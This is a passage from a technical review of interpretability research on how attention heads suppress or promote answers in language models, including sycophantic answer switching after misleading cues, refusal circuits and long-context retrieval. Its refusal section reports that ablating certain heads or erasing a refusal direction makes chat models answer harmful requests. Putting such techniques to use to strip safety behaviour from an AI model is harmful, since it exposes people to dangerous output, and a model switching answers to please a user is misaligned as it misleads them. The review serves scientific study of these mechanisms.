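| L5H8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| L6H3 | Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Without a head, illegal moves became more likely in its own region and slightly less likely elsewhere, so each head enforces the rules locally.

Amplification comes at the end, in the last MLP. When only one digit can still go in a cell, that digit already ranks first among the cell's nine in 98.77% of cases before the last MLP acts. A few neurons in that MLP then raise the logits of all nine digits by nearly the same amount, which promotes the cell over other cells without changing the order of its digits. Averaging out the neurons for one such cell lowered the right move's logit by 11.4 and raised the logit of another forced move on the same board by 0.66.

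In the Sudoku model, elimination does come before amplification, but not in the proposed layers. Heads in the middle layers eliminate some digits while promoting others, and an MLP in the last layer amplifies. Sudoku also favours this order because its rules work by exclusion. Kniazev and Fijalkow studied only one small model.

### Reader and writer heads

In larger language models, heads at a similar depth can change an answer, but it isn't always clear whether they do so by promoting or suppressing tokens. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that give up a right answer to a multiple-choice question after a misleading cue such as "I think the answer is B." They patched head outputs at the last position from a run without the cue into the run with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, patching the eight most effective heads together restored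 the right answer in 69% to 92% of held-out cases. Random sets of eight heads restored it in at most 8%.

Gupta and colleagues divide the important heads into readers and writers. Readers most often attend to the letter of the option that the cue suggests. Writers attend mostly to other tokens, but patching them restores many answers. In Tulu-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the first reader is in layer 16 and the main writer is in layer 17.

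The names suggest that readers detect the cue and pass it to the writers, which then change the answer. Gupta and colleagues tested this path only in Gemma-2-2b, where the writers also passed on the effect of three random heads from the same layers, so they may collect signals from many heads. The readers' attention is also ambiguous. A head may attend to "B" because the model is already about to answer "B", much as L10H7 attends to a word that earlier layers predict.

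These experiments count answers that switch back, and an answer can switch because the score for "B" rose or because the score for the right option fell. So they show that heads in the middle layers matter, but not whether those heads suppress anything.

Gupta and colleagues also show that a head's influence can change while its position stays the same. The last stage of Tulu-3-8B's training, which uses reinforcement learning, made the model more susceptible to cues. They swapped attention patterns between the versions from before and after this stage in layers 10 to 15, just below the first reader. For cues that suggest an answer, the swap moved each version 61% to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility, a range that includes results from a similar test in OLMo-2-7B. Swapping some random sets of Tulu layers had as large an effect, but these sets included layer 17, which holds the main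 writer. Twenty random sets per model that excluded all the relevant layers moved susceptibility by less than 30% of the difference between versions.

### Wrong counts in the last layers

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, had models complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right count was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than guessing. Yet a simple classifier could recover the count from the residual stream at the word's last token, with over 80% accuracy in most layers. The classifier worked even when the model then gave the wrong count.

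To find where the right count loses out, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 questions that each model got wrong. At each step they subtracted the right count's probability from that of the model's answer. The gap grew mainly in the last two layers, by these amounts in percentage points:

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last MLP | 4 | About 0 |
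| Heads in the last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| Last MLP | 8 | 7.5 |

Heads in the last layer thus matter in one model and hardly at all in the other. Using patching, Datta and colleagues identified one head in Qwen2.5-3B. When they replaced its output with its output from a prompt where the model favoured the right count, the result got worse by about 10% to 15% of the difference between the two prompts. They call this head L32H4 and place it in the final layer, but Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so either the label or the placement must be wrong. They found no single head that specialises in carrying the count from the word to the last position. That information seems to arrive in small pieces through many heads.

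Much of what they call suppression could be promotion of the answer the model usually gives. Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" almost regardless of the word, and the gap between the probability of "1" and that of the right answer grows whenever a component raises the logit of "1", even if the right answer's logit stays the same. Suppose "1", "2" and "3" all have a logit of 0 and the right answer is "2". If the last layer adds 1 to the logit of "1", the gap rises from 0 to 36 percentage points, although no component has lowered the logit of "2". The gap also had to be positive by the end because the questions were all ones the model got wrong.

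### Confidence in the last layer

A different kind of late suppression affects confident answers in general. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) applied the logit lens across the layers of GPT-2 small on prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". "France" becomes prominent at layer 9, and "Paris" overtakes it at layer 10. Both probabilities then drop towards the end of the network.

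Lv and colleagues trace the final drop in "Paris" to two steps in the last layer. First, most of the layer's heads attend to the first token of the prompt, and with this input several of them promote common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. This makes "Paris" less likely without directly suppressing it. When Lv and colleagues made these heads attend only to the last position, the capital's average probability after the attention step rose from 13.41% to 31.68%.

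The last MLP then pushes the stream towards an average of all token directions, weighted by how often each token occurs. To isolate this push, they fitted the MLP's output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant vector. Subtracting the constant vector raised the capital's final probability from 15.51% to 25.93%. (The main text gives the starting value as 5.53%, perhaps because the increase it reports includes the gain from changing the heads' attention.) The token frequency neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found can similarly push predictions towards common tokens.

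The evidence for the MLP step is uneven. Lv and colleagues projected the constant vector onto a plane and compared it with the direction from the right answer to the average token. The cosine was 0.976 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.661 in GPT-2 Large. A random direction in a plane would have a cosine of at least 0.661 about 27% of the time. They call this part of their account anecdotal and tested it only in the GPT-2 family, although they also studied OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B.

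L10H7 and L11H10 mainly suppress the country name, which fits copy suppression because "France" is in the prompt and "Paris" isn't. Blocking both heads raised the capital's probability only slightly, so they don't explain the drop in "Paris". The late layers of GPT-2 small therefore contain heads that suppress one repeated word, as well as heads that make an answer less likely by promoting common words.

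### Promotion first, suppression later?

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, measured promotion and suppression separately. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers, whether goals such as cooking a family dinner were short-term or long-term. In each of 160 pairs of prompts with opposite answers, they copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into the other, one layer at a time. They recorded the layer at which this patch reached a given share of its full effect on each answer's log-probability.

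| Share of the full effect | Raising the right answer | Lowering "long" when "short" is right | Lowering "short" when "long" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Layer 22 | Layer 25 | Layer 27 |
| 75% | Layer 24 | Layer 27 | Layer 31 |
| 90% | Layers 26–27 | Layer 32 | Layer 35 |

This looks like promotion followed by suppression, but the softmax would produce this order even if both logits changed at the same time. Suppose only the two answers matter, the rival starts 4 logits ahead, and the patch gradually shifts the difference until the right answer is 4 ahead. At the halfway point, both have a probability of 0.5. By then, the right answer's log-probability has risen from −4.02 to −0.69, 83% of the way to its final value of −0.02, while the rival's has fallen from −0.02 to −0.69, only 17% of the way to −4.02. In the real model, the logit difference passed its halfway point at layer 24,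 after the right answer's log-probability had passed its own and before the rival's did, which matches this calculation.

The calculation doesn't readily explain why "short" takes longer to suppress than "long". The model seems biased towards "short", since it answered "short" in all 15 of its errors on clear-cut prompts. That bias could delay the fall of "short", but it should also delay the rise of "long", and Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that both answers rose at nearly the same speed.

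In experiments by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, attention in layer 24 had the most influence, but some of the suppression arises elsewhere. Patching the residual stream at layer 27 restored 84% of the logit difference when "short" was correct and 80% when "long" was. After that layer, the patched run can differ from the run that supplied the patch only through what later heads bring in from other positions. The remaining 16% to 20% must therefore pass through heads in the last nine layers, even if MLPs then process what those heads write. The researchers did not trace it to particular heads.

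### How the method shapes the pattern

Ablation studies tend to find important heads early, and logit lens studies tend to find changes late. The measured effect of ablating a first-layer head includes everything that later layers do in response. The lens gives mostly noise in early layers, so it can hardly detect suppression there. So the difference in methods could partly explain why ablation finds early suppressors and the lens finds late ones.

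*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) shows how easily a lens reading can look like suppression. Marín gave models questions with a right or wrong answer appended, such as "911" or "999" for the emergency number in the United States, and used the lens to measure the right answer's share of the two answers' combined probability at each layer. With the wrong answer appended, this share fell to 0.08 in both LLaMA-2 13B, 85% of the way through the network, and Mistral 7B, 91% of the way through.

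Marín calls this active suppression of the right answer. But at that position the model has already received "999" and must predict the next token, so there is little reason for "911" to score well. When the right answer was appended instead, its share rose to between 0.77 and 0.90 late in the network. In both cases the lens favoured the token the model had just received, as Marín notes for the wrong answers. The study identifies no heads and changes no activations, so it can't show that any component lowers the right answer's share.

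Whether researchers detect suppression also depends on the statistic they track. Earlier researchers described the last layers as a stage in which a recalled answer is settled, because the answer keeps the top rank there. Lv and colleagues found that its probability falls in those same layers, which tracking rank alone would not show.

### Comparing the studies by depth

In this table, depth is the share of the network's layers up to and including the ones where the effect occurs.

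| Study | Task | Model | Depth | Effect | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Layer-0 Suppressors Ground Hallucination Inevitability* | Facts, negation, logic | GPT-2 Medium | 4% | Heads lower the factual answer, probably indirectly | Ablation, path patching |
| Kniazev and Fijalkow | Sudoku | 8-layer model | 50–75% | Heads lower digits already placed and raise missing ones | Direct logit attribution, mean ablation |
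| Gupta and colleagues | Multiple choice with a misleading cue | Tulu-3-8B | From 53% | Heads move the answer towards the cue | Activation patching, swapped attention |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Short- or long-term goals | Qwen3-4B | 61% for half the rise, 69–75% for half the fall | The right answer rises, then the rival falls | Activation patching |
| Marín | Questions with an answer appended | LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B | 85–91% | The answer not appended scores lowest | Logit lens |
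| Datta and colleagues | Counting letters | Qwen2.5-3B, LLaMA-3.2-3B | Last two layers | A wrong count gains on the right one | Logit lens, activation patching |
| Lv and colleagues | Capitals | GPT-2 small | 100% | Heads and MLP favour common tokens | Logit lens, changed attention |

The table doesn't support a general rule that early heads suppress and middle heads amplify. Its only early case is also the least certain, and some middle-layer heads suppress. But the studies differ in task, model and method, so they can't establish a different order either.

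*(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) examines five models of the LLaVA family, which process both images and text, on pictures that can look like either a bird or a rabbit. The logits of both answers rise mainly in the middle-to-late layers, starting at a layer that varies by model. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) looks at questions whose answer depends on a year. For these questions, attention carries information about the year to the last position, and MLPs in the upper layers turn it into a preference for the right answer. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, the heads that move Gemma 3 12B away from its original answer are in layers 25 to 34 of 48, and a head that lowers this answer does not necessarily raise its replacement.

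Some mechanisms do require heads to come in a certain order. A copy suppression head responds to a prediction, so it has to come after the layers that make the prediction. Similarly, a head that acts through another has to come before it, as in accounts of refusal where a gate head activates later amplifier heads. These dependencies fix the order within one circuit, but the circuit can begin at different depths in different models.

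Heads in the same layer can also work in opposite directions. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains both L10H0, a Name Mover that promotes the names it attends to, and L10H7, which suppresses them.

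## Can this kind of analysis explain why a model refuses?

Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. When Llama-2 avoids a forbidden word, researchers can follow that word's logit, but a refusal has no single word to follow. It can begin with "Sorry", "I cannot" or "As a responsible AI assistant", and it often runs to several sentences. It also depends on how the model evaluates the request while processing the prompt, before it writes the first word.

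### What the first token leaves out

A simple way to score refusal is to subtract the logit of "Sure" from the logit of "Sorry" at the end of the prompt. *Refusal mechanisms*, a 2023 blog post, applied this score to Llama-2-7B-chat on 32 instructions. Half were harmless, such as "Tell me how to make a pie", and half named something harmful instead. The score clearly separated the two groups.

The score is less informative about the replies. The experimenters ran the pie prompt and patched in the outputs of six heads from a run with a harmful object, at one position in the marker that ends the user's turn. The reply began "I'm happy to help you with your pie-making adventure!" and then declined to give a recipe with harmful or illegal ingredients. When they doubled the six heads' outputs, the reply began "I cannot fulfill your request". Both replies start with "I" rather than "Sorry" or "Sure".

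If "I" has a logit of 5, "Sorry" 3 and "Sure" 1, the refusal score ("Sorry" minus "Sure") is 2. A head that raises the logit of "I" by 2 doesn't change the score, whether the model goes on to write "I cannot" or "I'm happy to help".

Averaging over several refusal words helps, but the results still depend on the word they are compared with. In the single-author preprint *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) compared a set of refusal words with the first meaningful word of an ordinary answer to a similar harmless prompt. When the comparison word was always "The" instead, the overall ranking of heads hardly changed (a correlation of 0.98), but only two of the top five heads stayed the same.

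Judging the whole reply avoids this problem but is also error-prone. Frank had three language models sort replies into categories, then checked a sample of 120 against human labels. The automatic labels were right about refusal for 83% of the sampled replies from Qwen3-8B and 66% from Phi-4-mini. The two human raters disagreed with each other on 13 of the 120.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, which is one reason to look at the opening. But this depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe replies, up to position 128. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with one that introduces the training examples in stages. A score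 taken at the first token would not show this difference.

### Gate and amplifier heads

Frank looked for the components that turn a model's recognition of a sensitive topic into a refusal. In an earlier study, he had found that a simple classifier could pick out politically sensitive prompts from the activations of four models with 94% to 99% accuracy. But recognising the topic didn't determine how a model responded, since Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of cases and GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88%.

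In the preprint's proposed mechanism, a "gate" head in the middle of the network starts the process and later "amplifier" heads strengthen it. In Qwen3-8B, the proposed gate is L17H17, which attends to the sensitive word in politically sensitive prompts but to punctuation in harmless prompts with the same syntax. The amplifiers, in layers 22 and 23, attend mostly to formatting and position tokens.

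Frank used four measurements, first on 24 pairs of sensitive and harmless prompts and then on 120. The prompts for Qwen3-8B were about Chinese politics, and those for Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B were about harmful requests.

| Measurement | What changes in the run | What it records | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Nothing | Each head's direct contribution to refusal words over an ordinary answer | Which heads write towards refusal words |
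| Directional intervention | One direction in a head's output | How probable the ordinary answer is | Whether that part of the output matters |
| Activation interchange | A head's whole output, swapped between the two prompts | How probable the ordinary answer is | Whether the head carries information specific to the prompt |
| Gate knockout | The gate's output, set to zero | Later heads' direct logit attribution | Whether later heads depend on the gate |

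Direct logit attribution (DLA) almost entirely misses the gate, L17H17. Of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B, it ranked 149th on the 24 pairs and 292nd on the 120. It contributed less than 1% of the total, as did each of the amplifiers that Frank tested. Most of the direct contribution comes from other heads near the output, such as L35H25 in the last layer.

In the directional intervention, Frank took a direction that distinguishes sensitive from harmless prompts and reversed the component of each candidate head's output along it. L22H7 had the largest effect, and L17H17 had the sixth largest. Reversing the component instead of just removing it can exaggerate a head's importance.

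He then ran activation interchange on the ten heads with the largest effects. Let ℓ be the average negative log-probability per token of the answer that the model gives to the harmless prompt. It is low on the harmless prompt and higher on the sensitive one, and the difference between the two is the gap:

necessity = (ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(sensitive, head from harmless)) / gap

sufficiency = (ℓ(harmless, head from sensitive) − ℓ(harmless)) / gap

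Suppose ℓ is 1 on the harmless prompt and 5 on the sensitive one, a gap of 4. L17H17 had a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%. Replacing the head's output on the sensitive prompt with its output on the harmless one would therefore lower ℓ from 5 to about 4.95, and the reverse swap would raise ℓ on the harmless prompt from 1 to about 1.01.

These effects are tiny but unlikely to be due to chance. Frank multiplied necessity by sufficiency and compared the result with 10,000 versions in which he randomly flipped the signs of each pair's results. None reached the real value, even when he took the highest value among the ten heads each time. But he did not run the interchange on the other 1,142 heads, so L17H17 is only the best candidate among the ten he tested.

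| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed gate | L17H17 | L13H7 | L13H2 |
| Necessity | 1.13% | 3.37% | 8.45% |
| Sufficiency | 0.34% | 3.31% | 1.34% |
| Later heads weakened by knockout | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Later heads strengthened by knockout | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The knockouts are the best evidence that the gate acts through later heads, but there are exceptions. In Phi-4-mini, L16H13's contribution rose after the knockout, although Frank elsewhere describes this head as the model's top amplifier. The rise could be self-repair, or the head may not depend on the gate as the account requires.

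Part of the weakening may also be a general response to losing any head. On 20 pairs, knocking out L17H17 reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.51% on average. Knocking out ten random heads at similar depths, one at a time, reduced them by 3.91% on average and 7.66% at most. L17H17 had a larger effect than any of the random heads, but their average effect was still more than a third as large. The knockout also changes the final normalisation, which in Gemma-2-2B slightly altered the measured contributions of two heads that come before the gate and so can't depend on it.

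The heads are only part of the mechanism. MLPs supplied about 23% of the direct attribution on the 120 varied pairs in Qwen3-8B and about 61% on prompts that all concerned one topic. When Frank scored interchange by the direction that separates sensitive from harmless prompts, the most important MLP layers had necessity scores of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for the gate. He did not work out what these MLPs compute.

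For Qwen3-8B, it is also unclear how much of this concerns refusal. By the automatic labels, the model refused only 9 of 120 political prompts and responded to the rest in other ways, such as with evasive or slanted answers. All of these responses make the ordinary answer less probable, so the interchange results show that L17H17 helps move the model away from that answer, but not that it moves the model towards refusing.

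### From internal effects to replies

Frank tested whether the gate affects what Phi-4-mini writes. In a first screen, the model refused all 30 harmful requests both before and after he ablated the gate. For a second test, he generated 720 replies, and people judged 198 of them without knowing which intervention had produced each one.

| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
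| None | 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| An earlier selection of 26 heads | 14 |

Removing the gate alone left nearly every refusal in place, so the gate is not a switch for refusal. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect, since the confidence interval runs from a drop of 15 percentage points to a rise of 8. But only the groups that spanned several layers had a clear effect, so control of refusal in this model seems to be spread out.

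The test did not include random groups of heads, so changing any ten heads across several layers might have done similar damage. The number of heads alone can't explain the results, though, because the group of 26 had less effect than the group of ten. The raters judged only whether each reply was a refusal, so a garbled reply would count as a non-refusal.

In Gemma-2-2B, knocking out the gate weakened two of three later heads, but intervening on all the selected groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29.

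Frank also checked whether an internal measurement could predict individual replies. For 96 replies from Phi-4-mini, he compared refusal with the change in the residual stream along the direction for sensitive prompts. The correlation was 0.43 when he pooled all the interventions but −0.09 once he removed the average differences between them. The measurement therefore helps distinguish strong interventions from weak ones but doesn't show which prompts the model will refuse. (The second figure is uncertain, because under most of the interventions nearly all the replies were refusals.)

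Nine further models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, went through only the first three measurements. The selected heads had necessities of 1.0% to 4.7%. Without knockouts or generated replies, these screens don't establish that the heads trigger anything later or affect refusals. They also don't show that the models share a circuit. The head chosen can depend on the search method. In Llama-3.3-70B, DLA selected L77H47, while another screen selected L26H40, more than 50 layers earlier.

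### Other safety-related heads

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, report a much larger effect for single heads. For each harmful request, they ablated the head whose removal most changed the output distribution. Llama-2-7B-chat then answered 64% of the harmful requests, up from 4%, and Vicuna-7B answered 55%, up from 27%. Ablating one head chosen for a whole set of requests raised the share answered to 72%, so the effect doesn't depend on choosing a new head each time.

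This conflicts with Frank's result for Phi-4-mini, but the models differ, and the type of ablation matters. Zhou and colleagues found that disrupting where a head attends had more effect than shrinking what it writes. A head with disrupted attention still writes to the residual stream, but its output may be a mixture that never occurs in normal use. Some of the lost refusals could therefore come from this altered output.

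Results can differ even within one model. The six heads in *Refusal mechanisms* are also from Llama-2-7B-chat, and patching them made the model refuse harmless requests. Arditi, one of the experimenters, later commented that the model still strongly refused harmful prompts when the same heads were ablated, so they are sufficient for refusal but not necessary. A search based on ablation would miss these heads, and one based on patching into harmless prompts could miss the heads that Zhou and colleagues found.

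The location of such heads also varies between studies. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) finds the most influential refusal heads in the lower layers, whereas Frank's gates are near the middle. But the 2025 paper looked for heads that attend strongly to an empty reasoning section before the reply. Frank used a different test, which may well find different heads.

Some heads work against refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) studies reasoning models in which a classifier's score for the intention to refuse drops suddenly. A small fraction of heads, called Refusal Suppression Heads, have a strong negative correlation with refusal. "Suppression" here means lowering the classifier's score, not necessarily the logit of "Sorry" or any other token.

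### Directions for refusal and harmfulness

Studying directions in the residual stream avoids the need to choose a token. To find a direction for refusal, researchers usually subtract the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful prompts. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports such a direction in each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and erasing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones. The researchers had first tried to find a circuit of heads and neurons, but could identify it only roughly.

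This is stronger behavioural evidence than Frank has for any single head, because the intervention changes whole replies in many models. But many components can contribute to a direction, so finding it doesn't show which heads write to it or what those heads respond to.

It is also unclear whether the single direction represents refusing or the harmfulness of the request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this question in two Llama models and Qwen2 in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared the residual stream at two positions: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. The informative cases are the model's mistakes, when it answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

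| | Last token of the instruction | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model answers | Resembles refused harmful requests | Resembles answered harmless requests |
| Harmless request that the model refuses | Resembles answered harmless requests | Resembles refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the instruction group mainly by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt group mainly by whether the model refuses it. In Llama-2, the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction to Llama-3's activations made it refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%.

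To distinguish the two, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If both directions had represented harmfulness, both should have produced "Certainly".

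The test is more convincing for the harmfulness direction than for the refusal direction. "No" is a word of refusal, so the refusal direction may raise its logit directly, which could hide a change in the model's judgement of harm.

These results support Frank's distinction between recognising content and responding to it. Some head has to carry information from the instruction to the end of the prompt, where it becomes a decision to refuse, and the results suggest that a gate might do this. Zhao and colleagues did not look for such heads, and Frank did not test whether his gates read their harmfulness direction.

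Studies that look only at the end of the prompt can confuse a model's assessment of safety with its decision to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that the assessment is much easier to read at the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn than in the text the model generates. Based on Zhao and colleagues' results, a classifier that reads those tokens may partly be detecting the decision to refuse.

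Researchers also disagree about how many refusal directions there are. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues that challenged the idea of a single direction by finding families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, but steering with any of them gave the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A model can therefore have many distinguishable directions that all affect much the same behaviour.

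Where researchers measure the direction also matters. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a direction taken from the output of an attention layer helped Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B refuse harmful requests, while one taken from the accumulated residual stream degenerated. This is hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' success using residual stream directions, though the two studies used them for different purposes. The attention direction worked about equally well whether it was added to the attention output or to the residual stream. The researchers conclude that the difference comes from where the direction is estimated, which fits the idea that the refusal signal is cleaner in attention output than in the accumulated residual stream.

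*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) links individual heads to a direction shared by refusals of harmful requests and refusals due to missing knowledge. In three models, ablating the five heads whose outputs best matched this direction weakened it more than ablating random heads did. Patching the same heads into ordinary prompts strengthened it. The study doesn't claim to have found a complete circuit. Frank's comparison of internal measurements and replies also shows that a weaker direction doesn't by itself mean fewer refusals.

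### Features and attribution graphs

A direction can also be split into features. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* did this with sparse autoencoders and found a core of features common to all kinds of refusal. Other features are specific to one kind and shape the style of the reply. This could explain why the 11 directions differ but have similar effects. It also makes the opening words a poor measure of refusal, since they may reflect the style as much as the decision to refuse.

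Attribution graphs trace how such features affect one another and the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's production models. A graph of a refusal could include the MLPs' contribution, which Frank measured but did not break down. However, the method holds attention patterns fixed, so it could show what information passes through a head such as L17H17, but not why the head attends to the sensitive word. Each graph also explains the logits of particular output tokens, so researchers still have to choose which word of the refusal to explain.

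## Can it explain how a model uses a long context?

When a model answers a question from a long document, researchers often have a particular word to trace, which they lack when a model refuses a request. For example, if one sentence in a 50,000-token contract names Oslo as the place of signing and a user asks where the parties will sign, researchers can look for heads that attend to that sentence and raise the logit of "Oslo".

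### Heads that copy from a passage

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for such heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and asked the model a question that only the needle answers. As the model answered, they counted a head as copying a token if the token it attended to most was in the needle and the model wrote that same token next. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies.

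Wu and colleagues ran about 600 such tests on each model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Only 3% to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1, their threshold for a retrieval head, and roughly half to three quarters scored zero. Further training for longer contexts or for chat hardly changed which heads these were, and the correlation between a base model's scores and those of its later versions was above 0.8.

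Masking retrieval heads damaged retrieval much more than masking random ones. In one test, the sentence to be retrieved recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. With some retrieval heads masked, the model's answer mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them masked, the model made up a different, fluent recommendation. Masking retrieval heads also hurt step-by-step reasoning, where the model has to keep referring back to the question, but had little effect when the model answered directly from memory.

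A head gets credit in the retrieval score only when it attends to the same token that the model generates. Suppose a passage says that Yuki is beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question asks who has been to Paris. As in the earlier example, a head can attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write in the direction of "Yuki". The head retrieves the answer but gets no credit, because "Eiffel Tower" and "Yuki" are different tokens.

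Gema and colleagues found that the highest retrieval score of any head was 0.97 on ordinary needle tests but 0.03 on NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions require understanding the needle instead of copying a matching phrase.

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) also warns that the copying criterion can miss heads involved in paraphrase or reasoning. It instead ranks heads by how much they attend from the question to the context in realistic tasks, a method *DySCO* (2026) adopts. This method doesn't require matching tokens, but it still measures only where a head attends.

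### Scoring what a head writes

Gema and colleagues' method, Logit-Contribution Scoring, also takes account of what the head writes. It has three steps:

1. **Contribution of each position.** At each step where the model writes a correct answer token, calculate how much the head adds to that token's logit from each earlier position, α_j × (u_y · W_O v_j).
2. **Contrast.** Add up the contributions from the needle, then subtract what an average stretch of the remaining text of the same length contributes.
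3. **Average.** Average the result over all answer steps, using only tests that the model answered mostly correctly.

If the needle has n tokens and the head can attend to N positions, the score is:

score = average over answer steps of [needle total − n / (N − n) × total from the rest]

Gema and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers for a 12-token needle in a text of 3,000 tokens. The head adds 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki" from the needle and 58.3 from the other 2,988 positions. An average 12-token stretch of the other text therefore adds 58.3 × 12 / 2,988 = 0.23. This answer step contributes 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47 to the average.

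The contrast removes anything the head adds equally from every position, such as a general preference for common words, but keeps anything the head adds equally to every token. The score alone therefore can't show that a head promotes "Yuki" over other names.

To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues ablated the top heads on 800 new NoLiMa questions. They replaced each head's query with an average query, which spread the head's attention roughly evenly over the text. The head could no longer find the needle, but it still wrote to the residual stream. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. A perfect match scores 1.

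For Qwen3-8B, removing 50 of its 1,152 heads gave these results:

| Heads removed | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Random heads | 0.36–0.40 |
| Top heads by copying, scored on ordinary needle tests | 0.292 |
| Top heads by copying, scored on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Top heads by attention alone, with the same contrast | 0.148 |
| Top heads by Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.000 |

The range for random heads also covers smaller numbers of removed heads. The attention-only version in the fifth row uses the same contrast between the needle and the rest but ignores the head's output. It accounts for about half of the improvement over the best copying score, so the new method's advantage in this model comes partly from the contrast and partly from measuring the output.

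The top 50 heads also brought ROUGE-L close to zero in four of the other five models, which came from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. In Qwen3-32B, the score fell to 0.077.

A model that stopped producing sensible text would also score zero. Gema and colleagues therefore tested the models on naming the country a city belongs to, general knowledge, and simple addition and subtraction. Removing the same heads left accuracy on these tasks near its original level, so the heads matter much more for using the context than for recalling facts or calculating. Removing them also harmed ordinary copying from a needle in five of the six models, though less severely, so the heads are not specific to inferred answers.

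The heads also mattered on two tests that were not used to choose them. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and BABILong questions require tracking where an object is after a series of movements. Removing the 50 heads from Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. The new method's advantage over the copying score was less consistent on these tests. Across six models, removing its heads caused the largest drop in only six of the twelve model-test combinations. On MuSiQue, removing the heads with the highest copying scores lowered accuracy more in both Gemma models and in OLMo.

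### Is the test circular?

The method selects heads that write in the answer's direction. Removing them should lower the answer's logit whether or not they retrieve anything from the needle, so the ablation results could be partly circular.

To answer this objection, Gema and colleagues removed the heads with the most negative scores. They interpret these heads as contributing strongly to the answer, but mainly from text outside the needle. If removing any heads with a large contribution were enough to cause the damage, removing these should do similar damage. But ROUGE-L stayed close to its original value, as it did when they removed random heads.

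But a head can also get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit when it attends to the needle, as a copy suppression head would. A head that contributes −3 to that logit from the needle and nothing from elsewhere scores −3. Removing it should help the right answer, so this wouldn't test the objection. The control would be more convincing if it included only low-ranked heads that raise the answer's logit overall.

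The recall and arithmetic checks are also evidence that the top heads don't merely write whatever answer the model was about to give. If they did, removing them should have damaged answers that don't come from a needle as well.

### What the ranking leaves out

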